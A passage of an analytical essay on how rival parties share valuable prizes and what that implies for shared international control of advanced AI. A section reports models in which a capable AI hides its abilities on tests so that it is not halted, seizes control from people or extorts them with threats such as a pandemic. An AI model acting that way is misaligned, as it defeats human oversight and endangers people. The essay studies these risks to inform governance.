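The minerals may still not be worth very much. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that in November 2026 a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of seabed in American federal waters, or about 19 cents an acre. The bid suggests that seabed mining remains a gamble, though these waters are not part of the common heritage and one bid for exploration rights can't establish a market price. Governments may care more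 about having a supply of metals that China doesn't control.

The Authority would have trouble stopping a determined outsider. It has no navy, and the United States, which is not a member, has no share of its revenue to lose. Even a member has little to lose, because if 170 members divided the revenue equally, each would receive about 0.6 per cent, much less than it might earn by sponsoring a mine alone. But members can put pressure on a miner's suppliers and customers. The Metals Company, for example, relies on a ship from Allseas, an offshore firm based in Switzerland, which is a member of the Authority.

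### Sharing income without sharing government

The table sets out what happened as each prize grew.

| Prize | When the parties agreed to share | Later | What the parties did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Zone | Grazing land | About 500,000 barrels of oil a day | Divided the land, kept equal shares of the oil |
| Oregon Country | Furs | Farmland and harbours | Divided everything |
| Itaipu | A river without a dam | Power worth about $2.8 billion a year | Kept joint ownership, still bargaining over the price |
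| Deep seabed | Minerals nobody was mining | Minerals still unmined, but in demand | Members kept joint administration; the United States is acting alone |

Rising value ended joint rule in the two places where it brought in people who needed a government, but it did not lead to war between the partners in any of these cases. Oil workers and farmers need courts and police, and the states found it easier to govern them separately. Nobody lives on the seabed or in the Paraná, so the partners there could keep sharing without deciding whose laws applied to whom. Samuels made a similar observation about rivers.

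Revenue is also easier to share than authority. Two governments can each take half the proceeds from a barrel of oil without agreeing on anything else, and they can revise the price of electricity without renegotiating who owns the dam. But revenue sharing still requires some joint decisions, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lost more than four years of production in a dispute over one.

These well-known cases may give too favourable an impression. A 2005 peace agreement gave Abyei, a district with oil on the border between Sudan and South Sudan, a joint administration and a formula for dividing the oil revenue. Sudan's army seized the main town in May 2011, weeks before the south became independent. Abyei also differed from the better-known cases in that the two sides had recently fought a long civil war and local communities disputed who could vote on its future. Even so, it shows that a revenue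 formula doesn't protect a territory when one partner can easily seize it and cares about more than the money.

### Oil near borders

A larger study gives some idea of how often valuable resources lead to fighting. In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) measured how far oilfields lie from the borders between neighbouring countries and compared this with armed disputes since the Second World War, including clashes well short of war.

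In one model, a war may move the border, so oil close to it is the most likely to change hands. A country with no oil has much to gain from such a war and little to lose. If both countries have oil, war is more likely when one country's oil is much nearer the border than the other's. When the oil is equally close on both sides, each country risks losing as much as it might win.

The data support these predictions. Caselli and colleagues found that conflict between two neighbours was more than three times as likely when only one had oil and it lay very near the border as when neither had any. Oil far from the border made little difference. When both had oil, conflict became more likely as the difference between their oil fields' distances from the border grew.

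Saudi Arabia and Kuwait may have kept sharing oil after they divided the land partly because, with equal shares of the whole zone, neither could gain oil by moving the border. The large onshore fields lay in Kuwait's half, so if each country had owned only the oil on its own side, Saudi Arabia would have seen valuable fields just across the new border.

The study does not test that explanation, because it measures where oil lies and not whether neighbours share it. It is also observational. Countries choose where to drill and may avoid dangerous borders, which would make oil look safer than it is, while oil money also pays for weapons. The yearly risk of conflict is small, so even when it triples, most neighbours are still at peace in most years.

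In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding challenged the broader idea of resource wars. Meierding examined a century of conflicts and concluded that states do not start major wars to take oil and at most have minor clashes over it. An invader has to defeat the owner, hold the territory against local resistance, face retaliation from other states and persuade foreign oil companies to invest there. Even Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, on Meierding's account, owed much to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States was trying to bring him down.

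The two findings are compatible, since nearby oil could make clashes more common without making conquest worthwhile. The obstacles to conquest that Meierding describes also apply to shared prizes. Whoever seized Itaipu or the Neutral Zone would need engineers, lenders and customers to keep working with them, so a conqueror would gain less than the prize earns under agreed ownership.

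## What kind of prize control of transformative AI would be

Control of transformative AI could lack a protection that has helped to keep other valuable prizes shared, which is that whoever seizes the prize still needs the people who run it. Someone who seized the Itaipu dam would still need its engineers, but someone who seized a sufficiently advanced AI system might not need engineers, because the AI could do their work. How much this matters depends on what the prize is worth, how fast it grows, whether it strengthens its holder against the other claimants, and whether one of them could take it in a single move.

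### How large the prize is

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ enormously. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated that it would raise output by about one per cent over ten years, assuming that AI could profitably take over only about 5 per cent of tasks in that time. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered AI that could do nearly all human work. Output could then be used to build more AI workers, which would produce more output, and the economy might grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30 per cent a year. They thought this plausible but far from certain. After ten years at that rate, world output would be almost 14 times as large, compared with about a third larger at 3 per cent a year.

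Nothing like explosive growth has appeared yet. But Acemoglu's assumption now looks too low, given how much AI models have improved since 2024.

These figures measure what AI would be worth to everybody, not what control of it would be worth to a ruler. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, because competition passed most of it on to customers through lower prices. If the controllers of AI did no better, sole control would be worth far less than AI itself, much as Neutral Moresnet was worth less to Prussia than its zinc. But a sole controller would have no competitors and could use AI to take things by force as well as to sell services, so Nordhaus's figure is probably much too low for this case.

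The largest estimates of the prize include the long-term future. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the cluster of galaxies around our own could support about 10²³ people at once, more than ten trillion times the present population, and far more if minds could run on computers. If whoever controls AI in this century also decides what happens to those galaxies, everything people own today is negligible by comparison.

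Nobody may be able to keep control for that long, and a ruler may not care about the distant galaxies anyway. Most of them are millions of light years away, so nobody could use them for millions of years. A ruler who discounts the future by only one part in ten thousand a year weights a benefit a million years away at less than 10⁻⁴³. Multiplying that by ten trillion still leaves almost nothing. The distant galaxies raise the stake only for someone who hardly discounts at all, and no government plans that way.

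Bostrom concludes that, for people who do care about the very long term, reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A ruler who took this view should put up with slow and quarrelsome joint rule if it made a catastrophe even slightly less likely. But they would also have a strong reason to seize control from a partner who seemed likely to waste the future.

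### How fast it grows

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score is now 174, according to a dashboard of Epoch's data by Globaia, so progress since GPT-5 has been faster than the trend.

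A point on the index has no fixed value in money or military strength. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two top-scoring models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

AI may also be speeding up its own development, since developers use it to write code and run experiments. If each improvement helps produce the next one sooner, growth could accelerate. But better AI can't remove every delay, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for chips to become free.

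Some forecasters expect slower change. Erdil, who thought 30 per cent growth plausible once AI can do nearly all human work, has also argued that reaching that point will probably take decades.

The difference between a few years and a few decades matters a great deal for joint rule, because over decades partners could learn to check on each other and revise their shares. With growth of 30 per cent a year, a ruler whose discount factor is 0.9 values next year's income more than this year's. Nearly all the value of the prize then lies in the future and goes to whoever holds the prize at that point.

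### Whether it gives power

Some prizes make their holders stronger in later disputes, so each concession encourages a further demand, as with the road to Borne's capital. Fearon modelled bargaining over such prizes in 1996. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. At Munich, Britain and France let Germany take the Czechoslovak borderlands, which contained the country's main fortifications, and six months later Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands without a battle. The Golan is high ground between Israel and Syria. Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the two could not strike a bargain over it because whichever side held it would have a decisive advantage.

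Powell shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, whether they result from a concession or from something else, such as faster economic growth on one side. Suppose that A and B share something that yields 1 a year, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. They are equally strong and a war would cost each of them 1, so fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. B then learns that A's chance of winning will jump to 90 per cent next year. A will then be able to insist on 9 − 1 = 8 of the 10, leaving 2 for B. Even if A let B have all of this year's income, B could expect only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by waiting, so B attacks. A would willingly promise B more, but B can't trust A to keep the promise once A is stronger.

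If the same shift took three years, B could have all the income during those years. Waiting would then be worth about 4.2 to B, slightly more than fighting. So the partnership can survive a very large shift in power if the shift is slow enough. Goldstein likewise reports Fearon's view that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift.

AI seems likely to be a power-giving prize, but it differs from a hill in one way that makes joint control harder and another that makes it easier. A hill gives its holder much the same advantage every year, whereas AI can help its holder build better AI, so a small advantage may grow without any further concession. But two states can run copies of the same AI, while two armies can't both hold the top of a hill. If both states get every improvement at the same time, neither need become stronger. They would also have to agree on how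 many chips each may have, because a state that can run ten times as many copies will get much more work out of the same model.

AI is also harder to monitor than land. Each lord of Andorra could see whether the other had built a fortress. The same AI model can design medicines or look for weaknesses in a partner's computers, and an inspector outside the data centre would have trouble telling which it was doing. Brazil and Paraguay have not had this problem with the Itaipu dam, because both know what a turbine does, and Brazil's half of the electricity does not help it to take Paraguay's.

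### Whether one party could seize it

A seizable prize becomes more dangerous to share as it grows. The main argument that AI is seizable starts with one developer holding a modest lead, say three months. At the current pace, that is about 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would be 35 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best model of April 2026. The follower would speed up too, three months later, so it would not have to fall more than three months behind. But for those three months, the leader would have an advantage equal to something like three years of progress at the current pace.

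The leader would then have to use the advantage to stop everyone else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists this as one of only four possible outcomes of a race to build AI with general human abilities, but questions how one side would do it. It argues that the attempt would probably mean war, since the others would believe their survival was at stake. A leader with a three-month lead would need to disable its rivals' data centres, and perhaps their nuclear weapons, before they caught up or struck back. Better software alone may not be enough, because factories and armies take time to build.

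So far, leads have been short. The table shows how long some record-setting models stayed ahead of every other company's models, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Record-setting model | Released | First rival to match it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11½ months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3½ months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7 months |
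| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3½ months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 weeks |

The margins of error are often two or three points either way, so some of these leads may be even shorter than they look. Grok 4, for example, came within a fraction of a point of o3 after three months. By Globaia's count, the record has passed between companies 12 times since March 2023. In the autumn of 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's best model at 166 and Anthropic's at 164, with Anthropic's still ahead at software engineering.

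All the companies in the table are American, and a rival government might care more about how far its own companies lag. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by how long ago a proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the usual gap at a little over four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Raschka's figures.

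These gaps cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A leader that stopped releasing its models could hide how far ahead it was, and followers could no longer study its products. Matching a score is also easier than matching the number of copies that a leader with more chips can run.

At present, nobody could take the whole prize in one move with a lead of a few months. That could change if AI makes research many times faster. It could also change if a partner in a joint project copied the model and left, or occupied the building that holds the chips. Copying is less final than conquest, because it leaves the other partner with a working model. Occupying the only large data centre would be much more like Napoleon's annexation of Andorra.

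### When the AI no longer needs people

Unlike a hill or a dam, an AI system could have aims of its own and claim the prize itself. Mohseni asks when an AI that does not care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI.

The model has one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when people hold them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s. If s is 10, people are as well off as before with a tenth of the resources. Mohseni calls this break-even share x_h, and with this formula it equals 1/s.

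The AI turns each unit of resources into κ units of whatever it wants, if people get enough to keep doing the work it needs from them. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. θ therefore measures the AI's independence, from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them.

If the two sides fail to agree, the AI can use all the resources on its own, but people can do it some damage. Mohseni measures the damage as a fraction γ of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. The AI will therefore let people have a share x only if

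κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ), which means x < 1 − θ + γ

People are better off than before only if x is greater than x_h. So some deal can satisfy both as long as x_h is below 1 − θ + γ, assuming that people need no more than this to keep up their work. The AI's dependence on people, 1 − θ, and their ability to hurt it, γ, together set an upper limit on what they can keep. Once the AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and the condition becomes

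x_h < γ

This is the edge of Fearon's bargaining range for a side that is certain to win, where γ is the AI's cost of fighting divided by the value of the prize. Mohseni also requires that people's share leave them as well off as before.

If s is 10, people need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, so x_h is 0.1. If they could also destroy a fifth of what an independent AI could produce, γ is 0.2 and a deal is possible because γ exceeds x_h. If the AI becomes ten times as capable while people can do only the same absolute damage, γ falls to 0.02 and no deal will leave people as well off as before. But if AI also makes people's own resources ten times as productive, x_h falls to 0.01 and a deal is possible again. In general, a deal with an independent AI is possible if κ/s < D, where D is the absolute damage that people can do. For a given D, a deal therefore depends on whether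 the AI's use for resources grows faster than people's ability to live well on less.

A deal that could satisfy both sides may still not happen. Mohseni shows that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only the minimum that keeps them working or what they could get without an agreement, whichever is more. Both amounts can be less than people had before AI, even while the AI depends on them completely.

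If several identical groups can each supply something the AI needs, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. The AI's dependence therefore protects only those who control something it can't get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips, and they may not share the benefit with everyone else.

An AI that cares about people can leave them more than exchange would. Mohseni models such an AI as putting weight α on human wellbeing and 1 − α on its own output. For an independent AI, α must be at least κx_h/(κx_h + b), where b is people's payoff of 0.63 before AI. If x_h stays at 0.1, this minimum rises from about 0.61 when κ is 10 to 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. Mohseni warns that the numbers depend on the units, but the minimum approaches 1 in any units if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's needs shrink.

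A critic could dispute several of the assumptions. Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people, but doesn't derive this from the model. People might keep finding new work that AI needs. Mohseni also assumes that γ falls as AI becomes more capable, which is true if the damage people can do stays fixed. But destroying a more productive data centre does more damage, and if a war destroyed a constant fraction of everything, as in one of Powell's models, γ would not fall. The claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned with people also assumes that AI's goals are insatiable, and designers may be able to avoid giving it such goals.

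*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than people. If people can move between rival AIs, each AI has a reason to take less from them. Even when people cannot move, a patient AI limits what it takes, because people who keep little of what they make will produce less for it to take later. A stationary bandit who robs the same village every year leaves the farmers their seed for a similar reason. But this argument depends on people producing something that the AI wants. In Mohseni's terms, it works while θ is below 1, so the two papers disagree mainly about whether θ will stay below 1.

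Competition between AIs does not remove the limit either. Mohseni finds that if several AIs bid for human help, they will raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, which is zero once none of them needs that help.

The route to an independent AI also has a commitment problem. People who expect the later bargain to be worse may stop the AI's development while they still can, even though both sides would do better if the AI could make a binding promise. Stopping at the right moment is also difficult. If people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on their tests, even if it is well disposed towards them. Mohseni finds that when an AI loses little enough by hiding its capability and capable AIs are not too common, all capable AIs hide, so the tests reveal nothing when people need them.

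Mohseni recommends building commitment devices early, while people can still refuse to go on. Forethought proposes similar early deals between states, but in Mohseni's case one of the parties may later outthink whoever must enforce the agreement.

### Whether people and AI would fight

Goldstein thinks war is unusually likely between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He sets aside much stronger systems, because bargaining models don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills".

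One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win, because they would have no earlier wars to learn from and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Many people may also assume that AI will always obey, so they may never think of bargaining with it. Another reason is that the AI's power may grow suddenly, which gives people a motive to attack early and the AI a motive to strike before they do.

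Some of the most important bargains between people and an AI would themselves shift power. Letting an AI improve itself, even within limits, makes it stronger, while an AI that accepts an off-switch gives people more power over it. Neither side can grant part of such a demand without losing some of its ability to resist the next one. Bargaining over the Golan Heights involves the same problem, but here the AI might be both what is being bargained over and one of the parties.

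A war might also be hard to limit. Countries at war often respect boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so the two sides would have fewer obvious places to stop. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, partly to create such boundaries.

Goldstein worries about sudden growth partly because of research from 2022 in which models abruptly gained new abilities as developers trained them with more computing power. Epoch's index has instead risen quite steadily since 2024, and a steady rise gives people and AI more chance to adjust their bargain. But the index averages many tests, so it can rise steadily even if the one ability that would decide a war jumps.

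Even without a jump, each side's fears might cause a fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or tries to seize control. The game has one stable outcome in which neither side attacks and another in which both do. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first makes sense, though both might prefer peace. The peaceful outcome is stable only if the AI would gain nothing by seizing control from people who trust it.

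The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks an AI would gain little by harming people. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) argues for letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they can pursue their goals through trade. In a comment below the essay, Barnett grants that people will become easier to harm as AI takes over the economy, but says AIs will also have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in anyone's way today, but if they ran the world's governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to fight them.

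People harm many wild animals by clearing forests, without any hostility toward them. Barnett expects AIs to treat humans better than people treat these animals, because humans can negotiate and make agreements, and may use technology to keep up with AIs. Today's AIs might also want a rule that protects weaker agents, since they will be weaker than the AIs that come after them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the same discussion, doubts that AIs would follow such a rule unless someone could enforce it. He also points out that a peaceful bargain can amount to extortion. An AI that stood to gain from releasing a pandemic might demand money not to, and people would be better off paying. It could then demand more. As AIs came to lose less by fighting and people had less to offer, the terms would keep getting worse for people. In the end the AIs might offer people only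 a painless death, which both sides could still prefer to a war. Barnett replied that extortion would probably still leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth, but he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this claim.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking or using what people have, people lose nothing when it stops needing them. But it could make them worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. An AI with open-ended goals would want more of these however much it already had.

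Barnett and Mohseni mean different things by a low stake. Barnett argues that what people own would be small compared with everything else the AI had, while Mohseni compares it with what the AI would lose by taking it. In the invented valley of Arle and Borne, even a trivial prize was worth seizing when hardly anyone guarded it. People could be in Borne's position if AI became rich enough not to need their resources and strong enough to take them with little loss. An AI with modest wants might then leave people alone, but their small share of the world's wealth would not protect them from an AI that always wanted more.

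## How proposals for shared control of AI change the stake

A scheme for sharing AI can change what a partner would gain by breaking it, even though its designers can't choose what AI will be worth. It can exclude the most dangerous uses from what the partners share, give each partner a share that matches its power, make a partner lose something by seizing control, or slow the arrival of the prize. The most detailed proposals borrow from Intelsat, an organisation that ran nearly all the world's international communications satellites for over a decade.

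### Intelsat

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone. It sought partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The Europeans considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

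Each country's votes were based on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and a limit on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If the members were still deadlocked over a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

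The United States had secured these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and it kept that promise. The 1973 agreements capped its vote at 40 per cent, however much it used the satellites. By 1979 Intelsat had also taken over management from COMSAT, a private company the American government had created to run the system. Stronger partners in joint rule have rarely given up control on schedule.

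The United States could accept losing votes in Intelsat because armed forces had their own satellites, so the loss did not weaken the country in any later dispute. The lords of Maastricht had similarly left the fortress out of what they shared. By the 1990s Intelsat was also losing customers to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and with the Cold War over, its rich members no longer saw much reason to support it. They privatised it in 2001, ending joint control by governments because the prize had come to matter too little to them.

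Intelsat is hard to copy mainly because nobody can separate the military part of AI as neatly. Forethought accepts that AI has more important military uses than satellites did, but replies that the United States also depends more on its allies for AI. Allies can use that dependence to bargain for as long as it lasts. A hundredfold rise in telephone revenue would probably not have broken Intelsat, because members earned a return on their investment regardless of who held the votes. But if its satellites had become a hundred times more useful in war, the United States would hardly have accepted the 1973 cap.

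### An Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is deliberately specific, and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Members would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and would ban the training of the most advanced models elsewhere on their territory. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train such models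 themselves would share another 10 per cent, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Only governments would vote, in proportion to their holdings, so the United States could settle most questions alone. But decisions about the AI's basic aims, its deployment and the release of its weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, and any four could stop it. This limits vetoes to a few decisions where a mistake or an abuse would do the most harm.

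MacAskill also wants to make it hard for the United States to take over the project once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, each founding country would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founding countries agreed.

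Suppose the United States seized the data centres on its own soil and lost the rest. If the prize depended only on computing power, it would have half the prize, slightly less than the 52 per cent it already owned. If the switches were thrown, it would have nothing at first, but it could rebuild. The strength of the safeguards therefore depends on how long the other founders could keep it from running the AI.

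The table shows how long a shutdown would have to last for seizure to leave the United States worse off. The figures apply if the United States has a discount factor of 0.9, would certainly get the whole prize in the end, and would suffer no other loss.

| Yearly growth in the prize | Shutdown needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years |
| 5% | 12 years |
| 8% | 23 years |
| 10% | 65 years |

The size of the prize does not affect this calculation, because the United States would lose a fraction of the prize's value in the shutdown, however large the prize is. If the project suddenly became a hundred times more valuable and then stopped growing, it would be no easier to steal profitably. But if the United States expected that growth, it would lose little by going without AI for a few years beforehand. Fast growth therefore undermines this plan much more than a large prize does.

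The other founders could enforce a long shutdown only by refusing to supply chips and the machines that make them. The strongest objection is that AGI might help the United States do without those suppliers, so it could stop depending on them just when it had most to gain by leaving. MacAskill answers that the most likely alternative is American dominance with no foreign check, so imperfect safeguards are still an improvement.

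The draft treaty is temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. MacAskill sensibly wants to avoid fixing major decisions too early, but the timing could favour the United States. Intelsat's members renegotiated when the position of America's allies was improving, whereas a conference held after AGI might meet when the United States needed partners least.

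The plan also leaves out the most powerful rival, China, as a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could still join later and buy shares. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be split equally among qualifying countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent. If China thought it had a one in ten chance of winning a fight over AI, it would prefer fighting to taking that share once the prize was worth more than about 11 times the cost of the fight. MacAskill would also offer countries in China's position cheap access to the AI and a promise not to use it against their sovereignty. But China would have to trust a stronger rival to keep its word, and if the cost of fighting stayed the same, a hundredfold rise in the prize would probably make the offer unacceptable.

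### Owning shares in the company

Governments could instead leave AGI to companies and let the whole world invest in them. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, be able to buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, presumably the American one, would still write the safety rules and could stop a dangerous product. It would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell.

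Letting investors in many countries own shares in an AI company would divide income more than authority, as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait do with the Neutral Zone's oil. Bostrom expects that rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would defend the company's property rights to protect their own money. Rivals might also race less desperately if they could profit from another country's success. Much of the arrangement already exists, so it would not need a new treaty organisation.

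Bostrom argues that even a market full of rich investors would spread ownership more widely than an American state project would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide. It would be about 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else.

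The host government might still nationalise the company once it became enormously valuable, and most of its voters might approve. According to figures Bostrom cites, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares held by Americans. If Americans owned 60 per cent of an AGI company in the same pattern, the other 99 per cent of Americans would together own about 28 per cent of the company. The government would multiply that group's holdings by 3.6 if it nationalised the company and divided it equally among citizens. At today's values, that gain might not justify a dispute with investors around the world, but it could well do so if the company were worth a hundred times as much.

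Bostrom acknowledges that an AGI company might be more exposed to seizure than an arms manufacturer, because it would earn extraordinary profits and employ few people. Pension funds and governments could hold shares on behalf of people who can't afford them, so that fewer voters felt left out. The company could also put data centres abroad and give cryptographic keys to a group of countries. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries regularly sent their approval. For instance, two thirds of the countries together could stop the machines, but no single country could. Such keys might still deter seizure after a hundredfold rise, for the same reason as MacAskill's switches, whereas a politician's pledge probably would not.

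Bostrom considers whether investors need more than a token share. If people settle distant galaxies, someone who owned 1,000 of them could give everyone now alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1 per cent of that holding. That would satisfy nearly every personal want that does not depend on rank. But Bostrom doubts that this prospect would seem realistic enough to reassure a government in the middle of a race, and suggests that a block of shares whose price it can watch would reassure it more.

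### Promises from a stronger power

Both plans rely on the leading country to keep its word when it no longer has to. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Their concern is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder can get its way indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide one, but a rival might attack first if it feared that AI could.

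In their model, the United States backs its promise with a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it breaks the promise. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it does not, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. Dominating the rival is worth V_D to an aggressive American government and nothing extra to a restrained one. An aggressive government will therefore keep its promise only if

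m ≥ V_D

The rival can't tell which kind of government it is dealing with, so it wants a penalty large enough to deter the aggressive kind.

A government can't prove its good intentions by spending money in advance, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war and would be willing to spend the same amount. A promise is credible only if it carries a penalty that falls solely on a government that breaks it. Damage to its reputation is one such penalty, but a country that dominates the world may not need other countries' trust, and its voters may not mind a broken promise to an enemy. Leaders also change, so a restrained president can't guarantee a restrained successor.

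Patell and Guest consider a deposit more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Choosing a large enough deposit is hard because AI might make the country so rich that today's fortunes would seem trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant United States might take its deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

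Another option is to make an attack impossible. In 1987, Drexler proposed weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, and Patell and Guest discuss designs that fire only after an enemy attack. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would have to detect only its location, not who started the war. Developers might also train AI models to refuse to help conquer other countries. But rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret models and no ordinary weapons that could be used to conquer them. Even a model that reliably refused might invent something for peaceful purposes that people then used in an attack.

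These difficulties are worst if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Patell and Guest reply that real governments are much less certain. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being conquered. It will wait as long as it puts the chance of conquest below 20 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that the United States would then gain it, and the same chance that the United States would then use it, the risk of conquest is 12.5 per cent, so it would wait. Even modest measures can matter here. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, or developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave.

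If dominance became a hundred times more valuable, the penalty for seizing it would also have to grow a hundredfold. The value of a good reputation would not grow that much, but the value of chips held abroad might, since it rises with the value of the AI they run. Growth in the prize affects the rival's decision less, because a conquered country can lose no more than everything it has. A government that was willing to wait before might therefore still be willing, unless it had come to expect a large share of the future for itself.

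### Slowing the arrival of the prize

In Powell's model, rivals who would fight if power shifted within one year could bargain their way through the same shift if it took three. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI for a different reason, to give work on preventing its dangers time to catch up. He made this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

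The plan has five principles (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Three concern risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The other two concern the pace of development. Under the proposed speed limit, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

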